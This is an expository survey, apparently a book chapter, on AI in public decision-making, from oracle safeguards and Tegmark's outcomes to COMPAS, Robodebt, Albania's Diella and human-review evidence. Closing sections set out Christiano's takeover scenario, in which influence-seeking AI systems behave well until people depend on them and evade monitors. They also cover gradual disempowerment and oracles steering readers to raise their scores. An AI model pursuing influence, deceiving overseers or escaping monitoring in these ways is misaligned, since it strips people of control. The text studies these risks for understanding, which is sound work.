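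One partial defense is to ask for answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify. Another is to put the same question to several oracles built by different teams, and distrust the answer if they disagree. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), proposed changing the reward. In their "counterfactual oracle", a random device sometimes hides the answer from everyone. The system is scored only on those occasions, by how well the hidden answer matches what then happens. It can't raise its score by steering people, because nobody has read the answers that are scored.

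These defenses work best on questions of fact, but governments also ask what they should do. No program can verify that farms should get 35 units and the city 25. If a recommendation is hidden, nobody follows it, so there is no result to score. An oracle is therefore hardest to check when it recommends what a government should do, which is its closest role to governing. The executives in Asimov's story are in roughly this position with the advice they receive.

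### Twelve outcomes, sorted by final authority

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described twelve possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017), hoping readers would discuss which they wanted. The table groups them by who makes the final decisions, though Tegmark arranged them differently.

| Who holds final authority | Tegmark's outcomes |
|---|---|
| One AI, over society as a whole | *Benevolent dictator*: it runs society by strict rules, and most people approve. *Protector god*: it helps people from hiding, so that they still feel in control. *Zookeeper*: it keeps some people, who are miserable. |
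| One AI, on a single matter | *Gatekeeper*: it prevents anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can. |
| AI systems that replace people | *Conquerors*: they get rid of humanity. *Descendants*: people die out gradually and regard the AIs as worthy heirs. |
| People | *Enslaved god*: they confine a superintelligence and use it. *Egalitarian utopia*: they abolish property and share wealth. *1984*: a surveillance state bans research on superintelligence. *Reversion*: they return to simple technology. |
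| No single authority | *Libertarian utopia*: people and AIs live side by side under property rights. |
| Nobody | *Self-destruction*: humanity dies out before building a superintelligence. |

The grouping does not indicate how well people live. Most people under the benevolent dictator are comfortable, while those in the 1984 outcome live under a human police state. The category "people" is also too broad for the "enslaved god" outcome, since the few who control the confined system may rule everyone else. In the libertarian outcome, property rights protect people only as long as far more capable AIs respect those rights.

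### Policy aims for a transition

Most of these writers described an end state, but Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, asked what governments and companies should aim for during the transition to it. They assumed, without arguing for it, that superintelligence might arrive this century and could replace almost all human labor. They also wanted conclusions that people with opposing political views could accept.

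Their method, which they called a "vector field", looks for the direction in which people should shift their policy aims. Let X be the weight that someone now gives to an aim such as economic equality, and let Y be the special circumstances of the transition. The function f_Y(X) then gives the weight that the person should put on the aim. Suppose that one voter gives equality a weight of 2, another gives it 7, and the circumstances call for adding 1. The voters should move to 3 and 8. They still disagree, but both have reason to push policy the same way. The method fails if the circumstances affect every ideology differently, because f would then be just a list of separate cases.

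The paper illustrates this with wealth. A guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone would cost 5 percent of world output if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings. At that level even a slightly generous government could end poverty, so whether the powerful care at all matters more than how much they care. The paper therefore argues that policy should guarantee a minimum of generosity. It reaches a similar conclusion by considering risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger of building a superintelligence, so in fairness she should also share the benefits.

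They applied the same reasoning to power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. So as long as nobody knows who will build the first superintelligence, most people have reason to support an arrangement that keeps power widely spread. But the paper also calls for fast and decisive government, or else a way to slow AI down, and for the option of creating a singleton if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe. An authority strong enough for that emergency could also end the wide distribution of power, and the paper leaves to later work the design of institutions that could handle the emergency and still keep power widely spread.

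Bostrom and colleagues distinguished all this from the issues that dominated debate about AI at the time, including fairness, accountability and transparency in algorithmic decisions. They did not dismiss those issues, but they expected the transition to upset the principles and institutions that people normally use to settle such questions. A rejected applicant who complains that a bank's lending software is biased can assume that courts work, that consent makes a contract binding, and that voters can change the law.

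Consent might lose that role if someone built what the paper calls a "super-persuader", a system able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, because a signature would then prove little. The paper suggests that an agreement might count only if the human party had a capable AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" approved it. People would then have to trust whoever built the guardian.

Giving the vote to digital minds that can copy themselves would threaten voting in a different way. Societies that did so would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let the rich buy elections by paying for copies. The paper also discusses what political participation would be for if a superintelligence could gather all the relevant evidence and infer what people want without asking them. Participation might still be valuable in itself, or it might come to seem perverse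 once it only made results worse. The paper presents these as examples of norms to re-examine, without taking a side.

The two cases overlap on surveillance, where they seem to differ mainly in degree. The paper lists surveillance among its near-term issues and again as a special circumstance of the transition, because automated security could let a regime survive without the support of its public or wider elites.

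### Many systems instead of one

The Sysop, the Nanny and the sovereign all require one system to get far ahead of everything else. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, challenged that assumption in a long exchange with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills and much accumulated knowledge, most of it gained in small steps and spread across many organizations. Firms copy, buy and license one another's advances. To take over the world, one project would have to improve faster on its own than everyone else combined, including competitors that use AI. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to redesign its own thinking might find improvements that lead to further improvements and that rivals could not easily copy.

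In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson described a future with no single machine ruler. Engineers scan human brains and run copies of them on computers, and vast numbers of these copies compete for work. The economy might double every month or so, and wages fall close to the cost of running a copy. Many firms, cities and groups of copies hold power, though ordinary humans do almost none of the work.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI needs to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he observed that AI research already consists of separate tasks, such as proposing designs, training models and testing them. Developers can automate these tasks one by one, and AI can then improve very quickly without any system that rewrites itself or pursues long-range goals. He called the result "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection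 of systems, each with a limited task, a budget and a deadline. The collection would be fully general because one of its services would be to develop new ones. People could still build a powerful agent, but they would not need one to get the benefits of superintelligence.

For a water board, this might mean that one service forecasts the river, several others propose ways to share it, and others look for faults in the proposals. The board then chooses a plan. Drexler thought that people could prevent such systems from colluding by building them differently from one another, giving them competing tasks and not letting them share memories. In his model, superintelligence remains a form of decision support. The board still needs enough time and understanding to choose among plans it could not have written itself, and someone could still use the same services to build an agent or seize power.

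Competition may also remove human control without producing a single ruler. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which act will outperform systems which only advise, because they respond faster and learn from the results of their actions. Suppose two water companies trade in the same market. At one, an employee takes an hour to approve each trade the software recommends. The other lets its software trade at once. The second company gets the best offers, so the first must drop the approval step or lose money, even if neither company wants to give up human control. The leading systems of 2026, which plan and act across many kinds of work, fit Branwen's expectation better than Drexler's picture of narrow services.

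Bostrom and colleagues raised the same worry about whole countries. A country that delays a system to test it may fall behind one that does not, and a country that protects digital workers may lose business to one that exploits them. They noted that even in Hanson's economy of copied minds, only global coordination could keep incomes from falling close to subsistence. Bostrom had earlier drawn one of his arguments for a singleton from Hanson's model of space settlement, in which rival colonists without a singleton would use up the resources of space in a race to claim them.

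## AI in public decisions and the rule of human review, 2013 to 2026

While philosophers and engineers debated superintelligence, courts, tax offices and welfare agencies adopted much simpler programs. Most produced a score or did a calculation, and officials usually kept the power to decide, at least formally. Several did serious harm. Legislators, especially in Europe, have relied mainly on human review to prevent such harm.

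### A secret score in a Wisconsin courtroom

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a questionnaire and criminal records to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales. The judge cited the scores among other reasons in sentencing him to six years in prison.

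Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the scores because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept its formula secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges could consider a score but could not let it determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. Each report also had to carry written warnings, including that the formula was secret and that some studies had raised questions about racial bias. The sentencing judge had said, though nobody could test it, that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

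COMPAS only makes forecasts, which is the mildest of the four arrangements in the drought example. But its forecasts are harder to check, because a defendant in prison cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble if released, whereas a water board can compare its forecast with the river a few months later.

In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica compared COMPAS risk scores with new charges over two years for more than 7,000 people who had been arrested in Broward County, Florida, and were free to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

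Both sides could be right. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of every 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 60 percent of those flagged in each group reoffend. A flag therefore indicates the same chance of reoffending in both groups. But the program wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend, or 40 percent, and only 8 of 80 in the second, or 10 percent. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot equalize the rate of wrongful flags, the rate of missed reoffenders and the share of flagged people who reoffend. Someone has to choose which kind of fairness to give up, and a judge who sees only a number from 1 to 10 does not make that choice.

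Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, gave volunteers recruited online short descriptions of defendants and asked them to predict who would reoffend. COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for both the volunteers' pooled judgments and a formula that used only age and number of past convictions.

### Debts by averaging in Australia

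Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm through simple arithmetic, without AI. From 2015, the welfare department compared people's yearly income in tax office records with the earnings they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the figures differed and the person could not explain why, a program spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. The program averages her 26,000 dollars over the whole year, which gives 1,000 a fortnight, and so counts 1,000 dollars of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work.

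Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year. At its peak, the automated scheme sent out about that many notices in a week. Recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier. Some took their cases to a tribunal and won, but this corrected only their own debts, because the department neither challenged the rulings in court nor stopped averaging.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis. It had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from some 433,000 people and collected about 751 million of it. In 2023 a royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it might be unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further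 475 million dollars in compensation. Robodebt resembled the third arrangement, in which a system's numbers bind people unless they appeal, but no statute had authorized it.

### The Dutch childcare scandal and the SyRI judgment

In the Netherlands, officials did review individual cases. From 2013, the tax authority, which pays parents a childcare allowance, used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model counted lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

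The model was one cause among several. Officials also suspected whole childcare agencies of fraud and stopped payments to their customers, and they read the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's allowance over a small error. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry called this an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims. This would correspond to the signed recommendation in the drought example, where an official has the legal power to reject the system's advice but lacks the information to do so.

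SyRI, another Dutch system, combined data about work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. It sent reports to investigators and made no decisions itself. The government kept its risk model secret and did not tell people that they were in a report. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but without knowing how the model worked, neither they nor the people affected could tell whether it discriminated, for example against residents of poor neighborhoods. Unlike the Wisconsin court, which had allowed a secret score with warnings attached, the Dutch court treated secrecy as a reason to stop the whole system.

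### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Better programs and laws might fix the errors, secrecy or illegality in these cases. John Danaher, a philosopher of law in Galway, argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that a problem would remain even if the programs were accurate. "Algocracy", a word he took from the sociologist A. Aneesh, means government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in decisions.

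Danaher adapted an argument for rule by experts that the political philosopher David Estlund had discussed. It starts from the claim that some public decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them. If certain people are better at finding the good decisions, there is a case for giving them authority. Estlund resisted giving experts authority on this basis because citizens could reasonably object to any group chosen. Danaher replaced the experts with algorithms, so that if a program reliably finds better answers than officials or voters, the same reasoning favors following it. People then lose the chance to take part in decisions because they cannot follow the program's reasoning well enough to dispute it.

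An AI system does not have to be general or superhuman to shut people out of the discussion of a public decision. A program that only ranks irrigation permits can do this to farmers if its rankings are better than the water board's every year and nobody can explain how it produces them. The board may still meet in public, but farmers who speak there have no reasoning to challenge.

Danaher considered two responses. People could resist by refusing to use systems whose reasoning they cannot follow, but they would give up the better decisions those systems make. They could instead accommodate the systems by reviewing their output, monitoring those who run them, or improving human abilities with technology. Danaher thought review would become harder as the programs became more complex, and he doubted that either response would work without people giving up something they value.

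Danaher's argument is strongest where algorithms take over a decision that people could previously contest. Loomis, for example, could not question the formula in court as he could a probation officer's opinion. The argument is weaker where public decisions were already hard to follow. Few taxpayers understand how a tax office applies a thousand pages of rules, and most leave it to specialists.

### The European right to a human decision

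The idea of using human review to guard against this predates all of these programs. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct solely on an automated profile. The best-known version is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

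Article 22 has three exceptions: when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, and when a national or EU law authorizes it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, people have at least the right to demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The third exception matters most for government. A statute that let a system cut a farmer's water share automatically could be lawful under Article 22 if it also protected the farmer's rights, for instance through an appeal. Article 22 protects only human beings, so a company that owns a farm could not rely on it.

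Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if a signature counted as human involvement, any agency could avoid the rule by having someone sign each decision. European data protection authorities therefore advised that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture does not count. This is close to the distinction between legal authority and practical ability in the definition of decision support.

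In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a German woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the lender a low score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to answer for the decision, since the lender would not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have decided anything. In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman refused a phone contract, the court held that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. By this reasoning, a forecast can become a decision because of how people use it, even if the official who receives it is legally free to depart from it.

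Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and helping judges apply the law. The article does not require a person to judge every case, but overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

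These duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment in force since July 27 postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as benefits and policing, and from August 2, 2028, to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The GDPR still applies in the meantime.

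### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he found that some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Almost all of them depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, but in the experiments Green reviewed, people had trouble judging how good a prediction was, and their corrections often made the results worse. He concluded that the policies make it easier for agencies to defend their use of faulty software, because a human appears to be in charge. He proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then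 show by experiment that their form of oversight works.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This shortfall appeared mainly in tasks where participants chose among options, which is what a reviewing official does.

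Whether pairing people with AI improved accuracy depended on which was more accurate alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent, because people overruled the AI in the wrong cases. In a bird identification experiment, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent, because people who knew birds well could also tell when to trust the AI. Most of the systems in the pooled experiments were narrow classifiers, not chatbots or agents.

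Experiments with large language models have found a similar pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested how well 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent, against 74 percent for those with only their usual resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (Bean et al., 2026) tested 1,298 people with three models from 2024. The models alone named a relevant condition in 95 percent of the cases, but people who used them did so in fewer than 35 percent.

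Legal review, however, is meant mainly to catch the case that went badly wrong, or to hear a fact that was never in the data, rather than to raise the average score. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from GPT-4o, and for half of the doctors they planted errors in some of it. Those who received the flawed advice scored 73 percent, against 85 percent for the others. The sample was small, but the doctors knew the subject and had all taken a course on using AI critically, which warned them about this problem.

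Discrimination may be even harder to catch. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's research center, asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. It found that participants were as likely to follow a program that discriminated as one that was fair. A single unfair recommendation usually looks reasonable. The pattern shows only across many cases, so an official who handles one file at a time does not see it.

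Not every study finds that people defer to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare scandal. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than they followed the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, since people can also defer too much to experts.

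Officials in real agencies seem to overrule programs rarely. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the danger that a violent partner poses, and a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept its rating in about 95 percent of cases. That figure alone does not prove that officers accepted ratings without checking them, because they would also agree with a program that was usually right. Judging their review requires knowing whether the ratings they changed were wrong.

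The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and those of late 2026 are much stronger. Stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are probably harder for a reviewer to recognize. The evidence for human review is strongest where the reviewer has information that the system lacks, such as a parent's explanation for a missing receipt. There is little evidence that someone who signs off at the end of the process will catch whatever the system gets wrong.

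### What Albania's AI minister may decide

Diella, an AI system that Albania named a minister, has no legal power to decide anything. It began as a chatbot on the country's public services portal. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama told a party assembly that decisions on tenders would pass "into the hands of Diella", according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. Taken literally, that would have been the third arrangement, with a program awarding public contracts.

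DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that the list of cabinet members approved by the president did not include Diella. A presidential decree instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. When Diella addressed parliament by video that month, its script included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional", and opposition members walked out.

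Thirty-nine lawmakers from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of two decrees. They argued, according to JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister duties found in neither the constitution nor the law. The court rejected the request on October 8, 2026. Veritas' *Diella qëndron në qeveri. Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD* (2026) printed the ruling, which goes through three possible grounds for review:

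- **General rules.** The court can review acts that lay down general rules, but these provisions concerned only one person, the prime minister.
- **Disputes between branches of government.** The lawmakers were not a party to any such dispute, and it did not directly harm them.
- **The eligibility of officials.** Despite the wording of the decrees, there was no actual official whose appointment the court could examine.

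The judges also stated, as a general principle, that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. In the full reasons, published on November 9, they described Diella as a program without legal capacity that processes data in public purchasing. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions, Zëri reported in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

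Under the ruling, Diella has no authority of its own, but it is also exempt from the constitutional checks on ministers, which apply only to people. The court did not decide how far officials may rely on Diella's work. If a losing bidder could show that the program had in effect picked the winner, the principle about transferring powers might matter.

Rama has since described a more limited role for Diella. In a speech on the thirtieth anniversary of Albanian public procurement, published by the Albanian Government, he said that a "competent commission" would still make the final decision, using information from Diella. He also said that a very high share of the earlier steps would involve no human intervention. At a later press conference, also published by the government, he said that Diella would collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registries, in addition to its work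 on specifications, spending limits and bids. He said that anyone with an objection could have the whole process reviewed by hand.

Most of this does not exist yet. By the time of the press conference, experts had written 450 pages of specifications and the World Bank had approved them, but construction had not begun. In July 2026 the government expected a first test in 2027 and possible use from 2028, according to Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026).

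If engineers build the system as Rama describes, it will belong to the second arrangement, the signed recommendation. A commission would receive the specification, the budget and the ranking of bids from the same program, with little independent material to check them against. It could redo the evaluation by hand, but would lose much of the speed that Rama presents as the main benefit. The right to a manual review may protect bidders better, because a losing company knows its own bid and has a motive to look for errors.

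The decree makes Rama responsible for Diella, while the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) has run the system. In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court placed senior AKSHI officials under house arrest during an investigation into public tenders (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). Prosecutors allege that competitors faced threats and violence and that companies had to withdraw complaints, according to the Tirana Times. The investigation was still open when Diella completed its first year in office (ABC Color, 2026, *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA*). Rama has announced a new state company, Albanian Digital Solutions, that will work alongside AKSHI and recruit specialists for the project.

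The allegations concern people and contracts, not Diella's output. They still matter because Diella is meant to take tenders away from officials who might accept bribes. Someone must still maintain the program, connect the registries and set the criteria for evaluating bids. An official who wanted to favor a company could try to do so through this work, and one change could affect every tender.

The actor Anila Bisha, who lent the Diella avatar her image and voice, has sued for one million euros in damages. She says that her contract covered only the chatbot on the portal, and only for one year. The government called her claim baseless. In November 2026 it was still presenting the avatar as a minister in a video message on centralized purchasing, which JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reported.

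### AI candidates and AI-drafted laws

People have also tried to get AI systems elected, but the law required a human candidate in each case. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city near Tokyo, with a robot on his posters, and came third. The Synthetic Party in Denmark, led by a chatbot called Leader Lars, failed to collect enough signatures to stand in the 2022 parliamentary election. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and won 179 votes.

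Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024, proposed the most complete transfer of power. He promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the city's decisions and to carry them out himself. OpenAI, whose model VIC used, cut off his access for breaking its rules on political campaigning, and he received 327 votes. If he had won, every decision would legally have been his. But he had promised to follow every recommendation, so the second arrangement would have worked like the third, without any statute, appeal panel or limit on the subject. OpenAI could also have ended the arrangement by closing his account, which suggests that a supplier, rather than voters, may hold the power to take authority back.

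AI systems have had more success in drafting laws, which humans then vote on. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that stopped the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. Its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, revealed only afterward that ChatGPT had written it. Council members judged the text on its merits and had full power to change it, but they did not know that an AI system had written it.

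The United Arab Emirates has made such drafting a national program. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to write new laws and review existing ones. The office is meant to link federal and local laws with court rulings and data on public services, so that its AI system can track a law's effects and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking 70 percent faster. Rony Medaglia, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, told the *Financial Times* that the government seemed to want to turn AI into "some sort of co-legislator". In June 2025 the country's prime minister, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026.

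Both Emirati systems fit the second arrangement, because by law they make recommendations for people to sign. But their remit is much wider than that of a program that divides one year's water, because they deal with the rules themselves. A system that monitors how a law works, proposes changes and drafts the text also determines which problems reach the cabinet. Ministers can reject a draft, but they are less likely to notice if the system never suggests a particular amendment. In a country without an elected legislature that can block laws, few people outside the government would be able to notice either.

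American officials have shown a similar interest in speed. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Federal agencies must normally publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before adopting it, which gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes. They are less able to do so if an agency publishes drafts faster than they can read them.

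### Agents in government offices

By 2026 governments had also begun to use AI agents. In December 2025 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration gave its staff optional access to agents for work such as reviewing applications and planning inspections. A month later, the British government chose Anthropic to build an agent for its public website, starting with help for job seekers. These agents advise or assist, and an official or a member of the public takes any step with legal effect.

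A trial in Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older people, comes closer to binding decisions. Since January 2026, private companies in six states have used AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare will cover certain treatments, such as some operations for back pain. The software can speed up approvals, but only a licensed clinician can refuse coverage, so human review is required where a mistake would hurt the patient most. However, the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a financial reason to hire clinicians who agree with the software's refusals, so review can fail even when the clinician understands the case.

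The United States has also had a general federal standard since April 2025, when the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum requires extra safeguards, including human oversight and a way to appeal, when an AI system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. As in the SCHUFA ruling, the test is how much weight the output carries, not who signs the decision.

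Agents make that weight harder to measure. A reviewer of a COMPAS score has one number to accept or reject. An agent that prepares a benefits case may search several databases, decide which records belong to the applicant, leave out those that look irrelevant and write a summary with a recommendation. The official can disagree with the summary, but the agent may have left out a decisive record twenty steps earlier. To check for that, the official would have to repeat much of the search that the agency bought the agent to do.

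## How decision-making power could pass to AI systems

Control over a whole society could pass to AI systems through many small steps. For example, an official who signs an AI agent's summary without repeating its search gives up some control, although the law has not changed. The transfer could also happen quickly if a few people used AI systems to take power for themselves. Neither route would need a public decision to install an AI ruler, unlike the deliberate transfers of control that some writers designed in 2026.

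### Systems that pursue what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected an AI catastrophe to develop more slowly than people usually picture, and he doubted that it would involve a powerful, malicious machine taking its makers by surprise. His account starts from how machine learning works. Developers train a system by trying many variations and keeping those that score well, so training works best on goals that someone can measure quickly. For example, a campaign can test hundreds of messages to see which ones get Bob to vote for Alice, but it has no comparable way to test whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants.

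Institutions already favor goals they can measure, and Christiano expected AI to strengthen this tendency. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make residents feel safer. At first, this would probably improve policing. Once the easy improvements ran out, the simplest way to raise the score might be to hide failures or discourage complaints. Officials would notice some of this and correct the measures. But as the systems became more complicated, officials would need AI to design the corrections too, and that AI would also be pursuing measurable goals.

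Christiano thought there might never be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the automated systems' goals were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

No AI system in this scenario has sought power so far, but Christiano found it very plausible that training would also produce some that do. A system that seeks influence would score well in training, because good scores lead people to deploy and trust it. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, and few goals would match what its designers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending to have them.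 Christiano did not know how often influence-seeking systems would appear, and monitoring would catch them only as long as the monitors could outthink them.

Such systems would behave well as long as good behavior brought them more influence. They might stop once so much depended on them that people could not recover if many failed together, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. Christiano also described a version without any visible disaster, in which armies and government offices automate their work until, one day, military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. The leaders still hold their positions, but their attempts to respond may fail in the same way.

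The part about measurement extends a problem already seen in human organizations, which also learn to meet their targets without serving the purpose behind them. The argument about influence-seeking systems was a conjecture about training, and it depends on much stronger assumptions about what the AI can do.

### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies and governments serve ordinary people at all. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. They also steer them unintentionally, because the institutions cannot run without human work and cooperation. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of both kinds of influence as AI systems replace people in one role after another. It could happen without a sudden jump in AI ability and without any system trying to take over.

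In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and payment for labor has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century. A person can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas are paid to supply it, and because the buyer is paid for their own work. If AI systems do most of the work, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want.

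Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work. AI may be able to do the other work too. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would make the switch quickly:

- **Competition.** A firm that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that lets its systems decide.
- **Copying.** A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can run another copy of an AI system for the cost of the computing power.
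- **Regulation.** Employers must follow rules on wages, safety and payroll taxes for people, and few such rules apply to AI systems.
- **Expectations.** If students and firms expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, and then nobody is left to do the work by hand.

People might live well on dividends or a state income while AI systems made nearly all economic decisions. The paper calls this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer meet their basic needs. If data centers outbid households for land and energy, food and heating could become unaffordable even while total output grew.

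Governments have needed people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed rulers to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order. AI systems might take over administration, policing and much of the fighting, and taxes on AI companies' profits might replace taxes on wages. Citizens could still vote and politicians could still pass laws, but the politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means.

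The closest existing case is the rentier state, a country whose government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Such a government depends less on its taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. This supports the claim that rulers listen to people less when they need them less, but the outcome is not inevitable. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and remains one. Countries with strong institutions might therefore keep them for a long time after AI companies become the main source of tax revenue. However, the comparison may understate the danger, because rentier states still need human soldiers and police.

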